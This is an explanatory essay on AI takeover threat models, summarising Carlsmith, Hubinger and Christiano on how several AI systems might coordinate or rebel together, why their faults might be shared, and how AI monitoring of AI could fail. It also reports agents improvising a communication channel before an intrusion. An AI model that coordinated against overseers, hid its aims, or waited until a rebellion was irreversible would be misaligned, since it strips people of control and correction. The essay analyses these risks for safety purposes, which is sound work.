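Close competition makes it less likely that one AI system could defeat everyone else. It doesn't rule out a takeover by several systems. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage that AI systems might have over humanity:

- **Unilateral:** one system could take over without help from any other AI.
- **Coordination:** a group of systems could take over by working together, and they are able to arrange it.
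- **Short-term correlation:** people would lose control if enough systems sought power within a short period, even if those systems had no common plan.
- **Long-term correlation:** people would lose control even if those separate bids for power were spread over a long period.

He thinks people should try to ensure that no system ever has a unilateral advantage, and that this may be achievable if power stays widely distributed. But people may need other AI systems to achieve it. It might take a superhuman security system to stop a superhuman hacker, and an AI-run army to stop another AI-run army. If people rely on AI systems to prevent any one of them from taking over, those systems could take over together.

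This doesn't follow automatically, because the systems must also be able to coordinate. People could deny them private channels of communication, or rely more on software that has no goals and does only what its designers can verify. Carlsmith thinks such measures could be an important defence against systems that are only somewhat superhuman, but he is less hopeful about using them against highly superintelligent systems working in settings that people can't understand. Even much weaker systems can be difficult to keep from communicating, such as the OpenAI agents that improvised a message board before they broke into Hugging Face.

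When systems seek power without coordinating, the danger depends on how close together their attempts come. Suppose the authorities need two months to deal with an escaped system and can handle three at once. If twelve systems escaped at even intervals over a year, the authorities would be dealing with about two at any time, but twelve escapes in the same week would overwhelm them. Carlsmith therefore thinks it would be harder to make the world safe against a short burst of power-seeking than against the same number of attempts spread over years.

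Such a burst could happen without any messages between the systems. A war might improve every misaligned system's chances at the same time. One system's attempt might also lead others to try, because they hope to share in what it gains or expect people to inspect all AI systems more closely if it fails.

### Whether rivals would share the same fault

Rival AI systems provide more protection against a misaligned one if they go wrong independently. Suppose ten companies each deploy one system, and each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one system is misaligned but only a one in ten billion chance that all of them are, so a misaligned system would almost certainly face some aligned rivals. If instead any fault in one system is present in all ten, the chance that any are misaligned is only 10%, but in that case all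 of them would be.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thinks the second case is closer to what will happen. He expects the leading systems to be so alike that nearly all will be aligned to about the same degree, or nearly all will be misaligned. Many will be copies of one model, adjusted for different jobs, and he expects those adjustments to leave the model's goals mostly unchanged. Systems that help train their successors might pass on their faults. Even models trained from scratch could develop similar wrong goals if their developers used similar methods, since some wrong goals may be easier for any training process to produce.

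One critic agreed that companies would use similar algorithms but said they adjust their models with very different data, which might greatly affect alignment. People could also correct the faults of early systems, so later ones need not share them. Hubinger answered that organisations often copy one another's methods even after those methods have caused safety problems.

Another objection is that similar systems might still fight, as humans do despite being built very much alike. Two copies of a model that each tried to maximise its *own* reward would be rivals, even though they had the same kind of goal. Hubinger thinks copies could usually reach an agreement even then. That seems plausible for copies that can predict one another well, but nobody has tested it on systems with something important to lose.

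The leads described above provide little evidence either way. Seventeen changes at the top of an index show that companies can catch up with one another, not that their models have different faults. Companies catch up partly by copying training methods and sometimes by training on one another's outputs, which could make their models more alike. This copying keeps any one system from getting far ahead, but it may also make the others less reliable as defenders.

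### Handing power to AI

The danger from shared faults grows as people give AI systems more to do. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes the route to catastrophe he considers most likely. In his scenario, long before anything goes badly wrong, AI systems run factories and data centres, write most software, manage investments and would fight any war. People still make some decisions but rely on AI advisers to understand what is going on.

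In such a world, other AI systems do most of the monitoring for AI misbehaviour, because people are too slow and understand too little. That need not be bad. Even in the futures he is optimistic about, Christiano expects AI systems to become collectively able to overthrow humanity, but not to be motivated to do so. If a single system misbehaves, the others stop it or alert someone. He thinks the outcome depends on whether many of them would turn against people at the same time.

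He compares the situation to a human revolt, which can stay suppressed for years and then spread very quickly. While people are in control, a misaligned system behaves well because it expects other systems to crush any rebellion. If it expects them to rebel too, it loses that reason to behave well. Each system still weighs what it could gain or lose, as it would if acting alone, but its chance of success now depends on what the others will do.

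The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a small change in one person's willingness to join can decide whether a whole crowd riots. In his example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot whatever the others do, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who needed to see one rioter needs to see two instead, only the first person riots. A group of AI systems might similarly look stable until a small change, such as a war that made people slower to respond, set off a rebellion.

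Christiano thinks such a collapse becomes more likely the more easily the systems could win together, since fewer of them would have to rebel before the rest expected success. That gives people a reason to limit AI systems' power even when those systems seem trustworthy. People could, for instance, keep the ability to run power stations and armed forces without AI. Doing so would be expensive, though, and competitors that handed over more control might do better in the meantime.

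Small rebellions could provide a warning. An AI system that only wanted to control its own server for 30 seconds would probably try, and people would notice. But if developers responded only by training their systems not to do that, the systems might learn to avoid small rebellions that people could punish and wait until they could carry out one too large to reverse. Christiano didn't know whether training would teach this or real obedience. He put the chance of outcomes like these in the tens of per cent, and expected that if the problem was real, experiments would probably show this clearly beforehand.
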